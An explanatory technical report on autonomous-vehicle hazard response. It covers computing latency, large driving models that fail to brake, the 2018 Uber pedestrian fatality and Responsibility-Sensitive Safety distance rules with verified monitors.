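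*DARIS* (2025) describes several ways to predict how long a neural network will take to run. Running one network at a time makes timing predictable but wastes processor capacity. Engineers can also use the longest time measured in a ten-minute simulation, or keep updating the estimate from the longest recent runs, as DARIS does. The last method suits systems that can tolerate an occasional missed deadline. A maximum from past runs isn't a guaranteed upper limit, because a street busier than any in the test may take longer to process.

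Safety measures can add to the computing load. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) discusses guidance that recommends running several different networks and taking a vote among their outputs, so that one network's error doesn't decide the outcome. The vote can't happen until enough of the networks finish. A practical design therefore needs a simple fallback, such as braking, for cycles in which no plan arrives in time.

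### Driving with added delay

The sharp drop in performance that Weng and Yun found between 100 and 200 ms of delay began at about 150 ms, where collisions jumped and their network started completing fewer routes. At 200 ms, no version of the network completed more than one of its 12 runs.

That is enough to establish that the collapse was real for this network, but not that 100 ms is safe. Even if all 12 runs succeed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 22%. We also can't determine from four routes and one driving policy where the limit lies for other cars.

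In a larger experiment, *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested its driving network on 220 simulated routes, three times for each delay, and found a different pattern. The driving score combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and other violations.

| Added delay | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 ms | 80.3 | 56% |
| 100 ms | 75.6 | 52% |
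| 500 ms | 50.2 | 17% |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 1% |

This network still completed some routes at 500 ms, well past the delay at which Weng and Yun's had failed, so the 150 ms limit is not a general property of driving. Because the experiment tested no delays between 100 and 500 ms, we can't tell whether the score fell gradually or suddenly. The three repetitions reduce the effect of chance, but they all test the same policy.

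The limits probably differ partly because of what the car does while it waits. Huang and colleagues gave another simulated network, SimLingo, a 500 ms deadline and repeated its last steering and speed command whenever a new one was late. The car collided on 80 to 90% of routes. When they instead froze the camera image for bursts of up to 1 or 3 s but let the network keep planning with the car's current speed and position, collisions stayed close to the normal rate.

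An old steering command keeps turning the car after the bend has ended, but a controller that knows the car's current position can still follow an old planned path, because the path is fixed to the road. In the real laboratory vehicle, a network called LTF completed all three trips with its plans delayed by an extra 0.5 s and all three with an extra 1.0 s, but failed both trips with an extra 2.0 s. These trips covered a quiet 143 m route at no more than 14 km/h.

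Such tolerance helps with staying in a lane, but not with a pedestrian who stepped out after the camera took the image, because the old path may lead straight through her. For sudden hazards, the full age of the image still adds to the reaction time.

### Larger models take longer

Engineers want larger models in cars because such models may understand unusual scenes better. Many are vision-language-action models, which adapt networks trained on images and text to output movements or a planned path. Others are world models, which learn to predict how a scene will develop. Huang and colleagues found that conventional driving networks took 63 to 85 ms to run, while these larger models took 0.49 to 4.1 s on the same type of graphics processor.

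Models that reason in text are slow because they need another pass through the network for each piece of text they produce. *FactorDrive* (2026), which reasons in several steps before choosing a path, takes a median of 3.42 s on a data-centre processor. Its running time also varies, partly because some scenes need longer text. This variation makes the worst-case time even harder to establish.

General-purpose models are even slower. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four of them driving a real Toyota Corolla around a 127 m course of cones, with a safety driver on board. Each model requested camera images, then chose a steering setting, a speed and a duration. The car kept moving until the command expired or a new one replaced it.

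| Model | Median time before each driving command | Best progress along the course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.9 s | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.4 s | 6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.5 s | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22.2 s | 45% |

GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt in 4 minutes and 44 seconds, while a person could drive it in well under a minute. The car typically moved about 4 m between the camera taking an image and the car accepting the model's command. At 50 km/h, a car would travel 68 m in 4.9 s, so it would have passed the pedestrian's position long before the first command arrived.

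Slowness wasn't the only problem, since the slowest model got much further than two faster ones. Most attempts ended at the first corner, often because the model had misread which side of the cones to drive on. The measured times also include delays from the mobile connection and the software through which each model worked. Each model had only one trial, so the ranking could easily change with more. Neither the added delays nor the small number of trials could account for the gap between several seconds and the 0.93 s deadline.

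### Keeping slow models away from urgent decisions

One remedy is to run a large model in the background and let a small one drive. In SWIFT, two graphics processors share the work:

1. The slow network, a world model, studies several seconds of video from all the cameras. It starts an update every second, and each update takes 0.94 s.
2. It passes a compact description of the scene to the fast network. This description is 1.0 to 1.9 s old when the fast network uses it, so Wang and colleagues train the slow network to anticipate the next 2 s.
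3. The fast network combines the description with the latest camera images and plans a path in 110 ms, without waiting for the next update.

When Wang and colleagues hid the latest images from the fast network, its success rate in emergency-braking scenes fell from 88% to 62%. The braking results come from simulation, and the arrangement needs two data-centre processors.

Liu and colleagues built a shortcut into Apollo instead. When time is running out, the prediction program handles obstacles within 20 m first, and the planner plans less far ahead. They left detection unchanged because a shortcut there could miss the object that matters. The shortcut and better scheduling together reduced the worst-case latency from 203 to 124 ms, within the 160 ms limit for the hidden hazard, and avoided 93% of the crashes in their simulations.

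Calling a large model less often can shorten the typical delay without shortening the longest. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) skips the model on about 71% of steps. With one driving model, the mean delay fell from 539 to 281 ms. With another, the median fell from 171 to 107 ms, but the mean rose from 139 to 155 ms because the remaining calls took so long. The lower median doesn't help if a pedestrian appears during one of those calls.

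A second approach, distillation, trains a small network to reproduce the large model's judgments before the car drives. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a vision-language model to label simulated scenes as safe or unsafe, including scenes where a car should stop for a school bus, then trained a small classifier on those labels. The classifier runs ten times a second, while the large model reportedly takes 200 to 800 ms or more per image. In the paper's tests, the classifier was about as accurate as the large model and raised warnings earlier, partly because it also assesses predicted future states.

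But the small network can learn its teacher's mistakes. To save effort, Cheng and colleagues labelled one frame in ten and assumed that the risk stayed the same for the other nine. At ten frames per second, each label covers a full second, so this works better for stationary hazards, such as a parked school bus, than for sudden ones, such as a child running out from behind it.

Lowering the image resolution saves time more directly. Reducing both dimensions to 75% leaves 56% of the pixels, and an image network's computation falls roughly in proportion. Weng and Yun found that this hardly affected lane keeping but made their car run more red lights, because traffic lights are small in the image. Switching to full resolution near traffic lights reduced red-light violations from 42 to 15 within the same latency limit. However, the switch happened only 5 m before the light. A car needs about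 12 m to brake from 50 km/h, so a faster car would have to switch much earlier.

Cropping an image does more harm than lowering its resolution to the same number of pixels. Huang and colleagues found that when each method kept 56% of the original pixels, cropping changed the planned path 2.2 to 5.7 times as much. Cropping can remove a pedestrian at the edge of the image who, even if blurred, could still have influenced the plan.

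### Driving from a data centre

Data centres have faster processors than cars, so sending images to one can save time despite the network delay. Sharma and colleagues ran the same large detection network in 126 ms on the low-power computer and in 29 ms on a server. The server is therefore faster overall if the network round trip takes under 97 ms. They measured a median round trip of 22 ms to a nearby data centre, for a total of 51 ms.

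In the braking simulations, the car that relied on the server detected a stationary obstacle almost 20 m earlier than one using its own computer. The on-board computer ran a smaller neural network that took 95 ms. Using the server saved about 44 ms, which accounts for only 1.2 m at 60 mph (97 km/h). Most of the rest came from the server's larger network, which could recognise the obstacle from further away. A car with a better processor on board would gain the same advantage without depending on a connection.

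The simulation also assumed favorable network conditions. It used small images from one camera, and Sharma and colleagues added delays based on earlier measurements instead of sending the images over a live connection. When they raised the round trip to 55 to 65 ms, the server's advantage largely disappeared, and a fast-moving truck braked too late. With even longer, rarer delays, trucks braked too late even at 40 mph. Waymo says information takes 150 ms to reach its US remote staff, a one-way delay that would more than cancel the time saved by using a server.

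Dehler and colleagues use remote computing more cautiously. Their car offloads only planning, which raises its 99th-percentile response time from 0.319 to 0.450 s. At 50 km/h, the car travels an extra 1.8 m in the added time. It therefore uses the remote planner only while its distance from other vehicles is safe with the longer response time. When the gap becomes too small, the on-board planner starts running at a low rate. If the gap keeps shrinking, the on-board planner takes over fully. This takeover takes 54 ms, compared with 96 ms if the on-board planner were not already running.

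Eight test drives on public roads used a dedicated 5G network and a second car that deliberately created close encounters. The situation became dangerous ten times, including four times when it did so too suddenly for the preparation stage. The car could respond because it still had its own planner on board. Remote computing may save energy on a quiet road, but the car needs enough computing power on board to handle an emergency alone.

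## How a vehicle chooses its response to a sudden hazard

When a hazard appears, a car must choose whether to brake, steer around it or carry on. A mistake in identifying the hazard or predicting its path can delay the response far more than a slow computer does.

### From detection to a manoeuvre

A typical planner makes the choice in five steps:

1. It groups laser returns, radar echoes and pixels into objects and labels each one, for example as a vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicycle.
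2. It predicts where each object will go.
3. It generates candidate manoeuvres, such as gentle braking, hard braking or a lane change.
4. It plays each candidate forward against the predicted paths, discards those that end in a collision or off the road, and scores the rest.
5. It commits to the best candidate and sends the first part of it to the brakes and steering.

In the test cars that Uber ran in 2018, an object's label affected where the software expected it to go. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, if an object in a traffic lane was labeled "vehicle", the software assigned it the goal of following that lane. The software then generated several possible paths based on that goal and the object's past positions.

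The set of possible responses can be large. In *OnCue*, a study of hazards hidden behind other traffic, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) searched a library of up to 1,316 manoeuvres, which combine speed changes with sideways movement, to check whether a safe response to each hazard existed.

A car can choose a lane using a simple score. *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (Manzour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes one that adds up 1/TTC for the vehicles the car is closing on in each lane, where TTC is the time to collision in seconds. A vehicle 2 seconds from collision adds 0.5 and one 10 seconds from collision adds 0.1. The car picks the available lane with the lowest total. The score measures how soon a collision could happen but not how much harm it would do.

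### Separate modules or one network

Modular systems, which split these steps among separate programs, produce intermediate results that engineers can read. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) notes that engineers can trace a fault to one module, but that an early error spreads to every later step. Modules can also lose information. For example, if the detector passes on only a box and the label "pedestrian", the planner can't account for a pedestrian who is looking at her phone.

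An end-to-end network is a single learned system that turns sensor data into driving commands. The approach dates back to at least 1989, when a network called ALVINN steered using a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a laser range finder. Such a network can use details that no engineer thought to label, but its errors are hard to trace and it needs examples of rare events.

Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the company's earlier modular approach was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult" (Understanding AI, *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks because even the best models hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Both companies are defending their own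 products.

Modular and end-to-end designs also overlap. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a model that the company trains end to end but that also outputs objects and road features, and Waymo (2026) adds a separate layer that checks every proposed path. The important difference for sudden hazards is that engineers can write a braking rule into a modular planner, whereas a pure end-to-end network brakes only if it learned to during training.

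### Prediction buys more time than a fast reaction

Manzour and colleagues simulated a car that moved into a self-driving car's lane to pass a slower vehicle. The reactive version of the self-driving car ignored the other car until it entered the lane. The predictive version forecast the merge about 2.5 s before the other car crossed the lane marking, using clues such as that car's sideways speed, its position relative to the marking and the gap ahead of it. From then on, the predictive version treated the other car as if it were already in the lane.

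| Strategy | Braking or steering began, before the reactive car's crash | Peak deceleration before that moment | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactive braking | 0.97 s | 6.4 m/s² | Collision |
| Predictive braking | about 3.5 s | 4.4 m/s² | No collision |
| Predictive lane change | about 3.5 s | 0.6 m/s² | No collision |

Prediction gained about 2.5 s, about 30 times the 0.08 s that Liu and colleagues cut from Apollo's worst-case delay by adding a shortcut and improving its scheduling.

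The real advantage is probably smaller. The figures come from one representative run of each strategy, and a decent reactive system would respond to a car drifting towards its lane before that car entered it. The other car also merged every time, so the experiment didn't measure the effects of a wrong forecast. A car that brakes whenever a nearby car drifts a little will annoy its passengers and may get hit from behind.

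### Slowing down where the view is blocked

A car can't use movement to predict when a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van will step out, but it can slow down in advance. If she steps out 10 m ahead and the car brakes at 8 m/s² after the total delay of about 0.47 s estimated earlier, it can stop in time from 34 km/h. From 50 km/h, it hits her at about 42 km/h.

For their tests, Ma and colleagues added hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles to recorded traffic. In some encounters, they found no manoeuvre that avoided the collision once the hazard was visible, although seeing it earlier would have left time for one. They ran three versions of a simple planner on 61 such encounters with pedestrians. They measured distances in the same scenes with the pedestrian removed.

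| Planner | Collided with the pedestrian | Median distance in 4 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responds only to visible traffic | 100% | 41 m |
| Always drives more slowly | 12% | 24 m |
| Assumes hidden hazards | 24% | 17 m |

Slowing down prevented most of the collisions but reduced the distance covered by over 40%. In this test, the planner that assumed hidden hazards collided more often and covered less distance than the one that drove slowly. With hidden vehicles, it covered more distance than the slow planner (49 m against 37 m) but still collided more often (16% against 11%).

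Some of the slower cars avoided a collision because they arrived late or never triggered the pedestrian's movement. Ma and colleagues used a stricter measure that doesn't count those runs as successes, and both cautious planners scored 10% or less on it in runs with pedestrians. The collision figures therefore overstate how well these planners would handle a pedestrian who stepped out at the worst moment.

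### False alarms and missed hazards

When a car's sensors detect what may be a person, the car can brake at once or wait for more evidence. Let p be the probability that a person is in danger. Braking is the better choice if p times the harm of hitting her exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of a needless stop. If hitting her is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever p is above about 0.01%.

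A car that brakes at almost anything will make many needless stops, because it decides whether to brake so often. At ten decisions a second, it makes 36,000 an hour. If it brakes wrongly in one decision out of 100,000, it makes a needless emergency stop about every three hours, and each one could cause a rear-end crash. Designers therefore want confirmation of a hazard before the car brakes hard, but waiting for it may leave too little time to avoid a real pedestrian.

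Uber had chosen to wait, and on 18 March 2018 one of its test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was a Volvo SUV travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h). NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

| Time before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | Prediction or action |
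| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Steering plan no longer works; a 1 s hold on braking begins |
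| 0.2 s | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 s | – | Safety driver turns the wheel |

The Uber car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h). It had detected her in plenty of time but never predicted that she would cross the road. Whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving sideways. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as stationary. It also wasn't designed to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

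Uber added the 1 s hold because it was worried about false alarms. During the hold, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The safety driver could also take over, but the car didn't alert her when the hold began. She had looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her eyes returned to the road only about 1 s before impact. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

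Removing the hold would not have prevented the collision. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but it could increase deceleration by no more than 5 m/s² per second. Judging from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m away when the hold began. Braking from that point under those limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 56 km/h. It could have stopped about 8 m short if it had started braking 2.6 s before impact, when the software first classified her as a bicycle.

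The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated its system's response to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. In 17, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but they suggest that a simple independent braking system would have helped a great deal.

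After the crash, Uber removed the hold, kept an object's past positions when its label changed, raised the limit on braking build-up to 20 m/s³ and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In a replay of the crash data, the new software began braking more than 4 s before the original impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), so this doesn't show how often false alarms would occur at the speed of the crash.

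### Networks that describe a hazard and drive into it

Some newer networks, by contrast, identify the pedestrian correctly but hardly change their plans. To measure this in *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) took real scenes recorded at 5 to 40 km/h and inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car. They placed the object on the path the recording car had driven, at the point it would reach in 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 s. Only the pixels of the object and its shadow changed, so any difference between a model's plans with and without the object was a response to it.

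The tests covered six research models. Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive are vision-language-action models, while DriveWAM and SimWAM build on networks that generate video. A plan counted as safe if it caused no collision and, where map data existed, stayed on the road. The table shows how many percentage points the share of safe plans rose when the model could see an object 2.0 s away. NAVSIM is a public driving dataset. The other scenes come from a dataset published by NVIDIA, the chipmaker that also makes the Alpamayo models.

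| Model and scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | +35.1 | +35.7 | +25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2, NVIDIA | +34.1 | +15.9 | +25.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NAVSIM | +8.7 | +17.6 | +28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2, NAVSIM | +8.4 | +12.3 | +22.4 |
| AutoVLA, NAVSIM | +0.9 | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| ReCogDrive, NAVSIM | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
| DriveWAM, NAVSIM | +0.1 | +2.1 | +5.6 |
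| SimWAM, NAVSIM | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.3 |

Even the best result left 62% of the plans unsafe. With less time, Alpamayo 1.5's gain for standing pedestrians on NVIDIA's scenes fell to 21.6 points at 1.5 s, 5.1 at 1.0 s and 0.2 at 0.5 s. At 1.0 s and above, braking at 8 m/s² would have prevented every collision with the inserted object. The Alpamayo models had fewer camera views than usual on NAVSIM, which may partly explain their lower scores for pedestrians there.

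Poor image quality is an unlikely explanation, since an ordinary object detector found 99.3% of the inserted objects. The Alpamayo models write a short piece of reasoning before they plan. For the vast majority of inserted pedestrians, this text mentioned the pedestrian and called for slowing or stopping, yet most planned paths didn't slow enough. When the researchers replaced the text with an instruction to stop immediately, most plans still ended in a collision. The models made a different error with inserted cars, which Alpamayo 1.5 described as stationary only 33% of the time and Alpamayo 2 only 24%.

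Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found a likely reason in Alpamayo 1.5. They removed its inputs one at a time and found that the record of the car's recent movement affected the planned forward motion roughly ten times as much as the camera images did. In ordinary traffic, a car's speed usually changes little over a few seconds, so a network can imitate human drivers quite well by keeping the car near its current speed.

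Cercola and colleagues also let the model replan repeatedly in simulation. In 24 scenes where it had to brake for a stopped vehicle ahead, it slowed a little but hit the vehicle in 13. They then gave the planning process the obstacle's exact position and a penalty for paths that ran into it. Without any retraining, the model had no collisions. It could therefore plan adequate braking, but its own perception of the obstacle had too little influence on the plan.

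Brief training can strengthen that influence. Theodoridis and colleagues fine-tuned ReCogDrive on edited scenes with target paths in which the vehicle braked for the inserted object. They mixed in equal numbers of ordinary scenes and scenes with the object beside the path, so that the model wouldn't learn to brake for every inserted object. The training changed only the part of the network that outputs the path. After 276 steps, the average gain in safe plans rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points.

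The model also gained 28.1 points on animals, which were absent from the training scenes. In unedited images of real stationary vehicles, where the researchers changed only the speed reported to the model, the share of safe plans rose from 7% to 54%. The model's score on ordinary driving barely changed, from 86.2 to 86.0. This suggests that the model could already recognise a blocked path but had lacked examples of emergency braking.

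ReactBench-AD scores single planned paths from research models, so it doesn't measure how often deployed vehicles crash. A car on the road would replan and might brake a moment later, although in simulations by Cercola and colleagues, replanning didn't reliably correct Alpamayo 1.5's errors. A vehicle may also have other software to fall back on. *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (日経ビジネス電子版, 2026), a Japanese report on an industry summit, describes an NVIDIA design in which a conventional planner and a reasoning model each propose a path and another layer chooses between them.

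### Avoiding a collision without reacting

A car can also avoid hitting a pedestrian or cyclist without having responded to them at all. Ma and colleagues kept the place and time of each possible collision fixed and made the hazard visible 1, 2 or 3 s beforehand. More warning helped a planner called PDM-Closed, which compares several candidate paths. Its collision rate with cyclists fell from 59.1% with 1 s of warning to 5.5% with 3 s.

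LatentDriver, a learned planner, collided more often when it had more warning. In 29 situations, it avoided the cyclist with 1 s of warning but hit the same cyclist with 3 s. In the 1 s runs, LatentDriver was typically about 1 s ahead of the car the researchers had used to time the encounter, so it had probably passed before the cyclist arrived. With 3 s of warning, its median peak braking in those situations was zero. The cyclist also had to move faster in the 1 s runs, so warning time wasn't the only difference. Still, a test with only 1 s of warning would have made LatentDriver look much more responsive than it was.

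Additional training also helped LatentDriver, but with worse side effects than for ReCogDrive. In 484 encounters where a safe response existed, LatentDriver collided in 24% after training on examples of safe manoeuvres, compared with 78% after the same amount of training on ordinary driving alone. Without a hazard, however, its average distance over 8 s fell from 71 to 58 m, and it touched other road users in 4.6% of tests instead of 0.4%. ReactBench-AD may have missed such side effects because it didn't let the fine-tuned model drive.

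In 78% of those 484 encounters, the car would still have had a safe manoeuvre available if it had started 0.5 s late.

### When a collision can't be avoided

Sometimes no response is fast enough. In ReactBench-AD scenes with an object 0.5 s away, braking at 8 m/s² could not avoid the object in 22% of the NAVSIM scenes and 28% of the NVIDIA scenes. Nobody can weigh one person's safety against another's in that time, but engineers have already done so, deliberately or not, through the penalties they assigned to candidate paths and the examples they used for training. For instance, Uber's software didn't brake hard when doing so could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The NTSB concluded that this increased the risk of testing on public roads, and Uber later changed it.

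Supporters of explicit ethical rules argue that these choices should be public. If a planner compares hitting a pedestrian with swerving towards an oncoming car, its scores already contain a judgment about who should bear the risk. Without common rules, each manufacturer makes that judgment privately and has a commercial reason to favour its own passengers. In 2017, a German government ethics commission proposed such rules, which put human life above property and animals and prohibited choosing between victims by age, sex or health.

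Public opinion doesn't settle what the rules should be. In the Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, millions of people chose online whom a car should spare, and they tended to favour the young over the old. The German commission's rules forbid that preference.

Critics reply that true dilemmas are rare and that a car seldom has enough information to resolve one. It would have to identify everyone involved and predict the injuries on each path. Uber's software kept switching its classification of one woman between vehicle, bicycle and unknown. A car that could make those predictions reliably would usually have had enough information to brake earlier. Braking also helps without the car having to compare victims. Braking hard for 5 m from 50 km/h cuts the impact speed to about 38 km/h and removes 41% of the car's kinetic energy. Swerving uses some of the tyre grip needed for braking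 and may endanger someone who was previously safe.

The critics are right about priorities, because better prediction and earlier braking will prevent far more deaths than ranking victims. But a few explicit rules, such as always braking to reduce the severity of a crash, take little effort and would have ruled out Uber's design. The argument for openness also applies to routine choices, such as how fast to pass a row of parked vans. Driving past at 50 km/h instead of 34 km/h saves the passengers a few seconds but puts anyone who steps out at greater risk.

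## Safe-distance rules and the monitors that enforce them

Some learned planners describe a pedestrian correctly and then drive into her. One safeguard is to write the most important driving rules as formulas and have a small, separate program enforce them.

The best-known rules of this kind are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed them in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. RSS covers following distance, cutting in, right of way, blocked views and evasive action. The rule for following distance is the simplest and shows how the method works.

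### The following distance

Two cars are driving in the same lane when the front one brakes hard without warning. The rear car must be far enough back to stop behind it, even if the rear car was speeding up at that moment and takes as long as it ever does to respond. The smallest gap that guarantees this is

d = max(0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B))

where

- vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars
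- ρ is the response time, the longest the rear car takes to start braking
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b is the braking that the rear car guarantees afterwards
- B is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, by which time its speed has risen to vᵣ + aρ. The third term is its braking distance from that speed. The front car travels v_f²/(2B) while braking, so the formula subtracts that distance. If the front car is much faster, the result can be negative, and the required gap is then zero.

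Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s².

| | ρ = 0.5 s | ρ = 1.5 s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rear car travels before braking | 12.75 m | 39.75 m |
| Rear car travels while braking | 84.5 m | 98 m |
| Front car travels while braking | 39 m | 39 m |
| Required gap | 58 m | 99 m |

An extra second of response time adds about 40 m to the gap, although the car covers only 25 m in a second at its original speed. The rest is added because the rule assumes the car accelerates during the response time, so it travels farther before braking and takes longer to stop. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo's (2022) introduction to the logic of the rules, gives an example with the same a, b and B but a response time of 0.3 s, which would reduce the gap to about 50 m.

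### The required response and the proof

When the gap falls below d, the rear car has up to ρ seconds to respond, during which it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must stay where it is.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following these rules never hits the car in front:

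1. The car starts its trip with a safe gap.
2. While the gap stays safe there is no collision, because the gap must become unsafe before it can shrink to nothing.
3. At the moment the gap becomes unsafe, it is still just large enough for the required response to work, even if the front car brakes at B. The rear car therefore restores a safe gap or stops without a collision.
4. A stopped car sets off again only when the gap is safe, which returns the argument to step 1.

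Because of the proof, the car only has to check the current speeds and gap in each cycle instead of forecasting traffic minutes ahead. It can also check each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest of the resulting limits, which keeps the computation small.

RSS defines a similar minimum distance sideways. Dehler and colleagues explain that a situation counts as dangerous only when both distances are too small, so two cars can drive side by side in neighbouring lanes. The car responds in whichever direction became unsafe last. It brakes if it catches up with a vehicle in its lane, and stops its own sideways movement if it and a vehicle alongside drift towards each other.

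The proof of the safe-distance formula assumes that the front car can brake harder than the rear car is required to (B > b). If so, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, and the formula covers both moments. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found that if the rear car has better brakes, the formula can miss a collision between those two moments.

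For example, a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 9 m/s² may come up behind a lorry at 20 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s². Ignoring response time, each needs 50 m to stop, so the formula gives a required gap of zero. But the car is faster than the lorry for the first 2 s of braking and gains 10 m on it, so it needs a gap of at least 10 m. Koopman and colleagues added a second calculation for such cases. The original theorem is correct under its assumption, but an engineer who lowered B for lorries to follow them more closely could break that assumption without noticing.

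### What formal verification established

A proof on paper can contain slips, so Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked the following rules by computer in *Slow Down, Move Over*. They used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine a computer's step-by-step decisions with continuous motion. They proved three main results:

- No controller that obeys the rules can hit the car in front, however it chooses its acceleration within the permitted limits. The key fact is that the point where the rear car could stop always remains behind the point where the front car could stop.
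- The same holds for two cars driving towards each other in one lane, if both brake when required.
- The required gap is the smallest that works. If the cars start even slightly closer together, some permitted behaviour leads to a collision.

The third result shows that no formula can give a shorter safe gap unless it assumes a faster response, better brakes or a front car that brakes less sharply.

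Strauss and Mitsch also derived monitors from the proved model and tested one in simulation on a deliberately faulty controller. The monitor raised an alarm when the rear car kept accelerating for one step after it should have started braking. At that point, the required response would still have prevented the crash.

They left sideways movement for later work, and their model of motion doesn't include tyre friction. A computer-checked proof confirms the algebra, but it can't show that a real car will brake at 4 m/s² on the road in front of it.

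### When the assumptions fail

Grip is the least certain of the quantities in the formula. Koopman and colleagues calculated the required gap at 25 m/s for different braking abilities, with a response time of 0.5 s. The gap was about 40 m when the rear car could brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car braked at no more than 1 g (1 g is 9.8 m/s²). It was 695 m when the rear car was on ice and the front car was still on good road.

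Using the icy figure all year would make the car useless. Koopman and colleagues therefore suggest dividing the operating conditions into many small sets, such as flat dry road or a hill with possible ice, each with its own worst case. The car switches between them using its sensors, maps and weather reports. On a near-freezing day it would slow down before a bridge, where ice forms first. This makes the formula practical, but the guarantee depends on choosing the right set. The average grip over a kilometre is also little help if the car is on the one icy patch.

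A second assumption is that the front car won't brake harder than B. This usually holds, but the front car may stop much faster if it hits a fallen boulder. It may also swerve around a stationary vehicle that is already too close to the car behind. Setting B higher covers more of these events, and in the extreme case the car assumes everything ahead is stationary. In the worked example with ρ = 0.5 s, that extreme case raises the gap from 58 m to 97 m.

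The formula also needs accurate speeds and distances. Filtering can remove most sensor noise, but Koopman and colleagues point out that there is always some chance of a run of bad measurements long enough to cause a crash.

### Avoiding blame and avoiding collisions

RSS is meant to guarantee that a car won't cause an accident, but the car can still be in one that others cause. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that no stronger guarantee is possible. A car surrounded by others on a motorway can't escape if one of them swerves into it, and it can only rule out that situation by not driving.

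A car can follow the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules and still collide with a pedestrian. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) trained a program to make a simulated car fail at a pedestrian crossing by controlling the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. In one collision, the car braked strongly, but the pedestrian ran into its front corner. RSS classified the car's behaviour as proper at every step.

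Most of the collisions the program first found were not the car's fault. When Corso and colleagues rewarded the program for finding improper behaviour by the car, it found more useful failures, including one in which sensor noise caused the car not to stop at all for a pedestrian in front of it. RSS is good at separating these two kinds of collision, which helps because engineers learn little from cases where a pedestrian walks into the side of a passing car.

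Defining responsibility precisely has practical benefits. Hasuo argues that manufacturers currently face a vague and potentially very large liability, and that clear rules would define its limits. Drivers also rely on one another to behave reasonably, and traffic could not move if everyone had to plan for the worst everyone else might do.

Still, the definition can favor a manufacturer that chooses the values of ρ, b and B itself, because it then helps decide which crashes are someone else's fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that regulators set these values. Another of the rules limits the problem by requiring a car to avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Mobileye gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in the car's path, and accepts that the car may have to break lane rules to get around it.

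Qi (2024) concludes in *Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow* that RSS alone can't guarantee safety among human drivers. That seems right, since human drivers break the rules every day. Following RSS is a sensible minimum for a self-driving car, but a company that reports only the crashes its cars caused omits some that a more careful car would have avoided.

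### Caution and traffic flow

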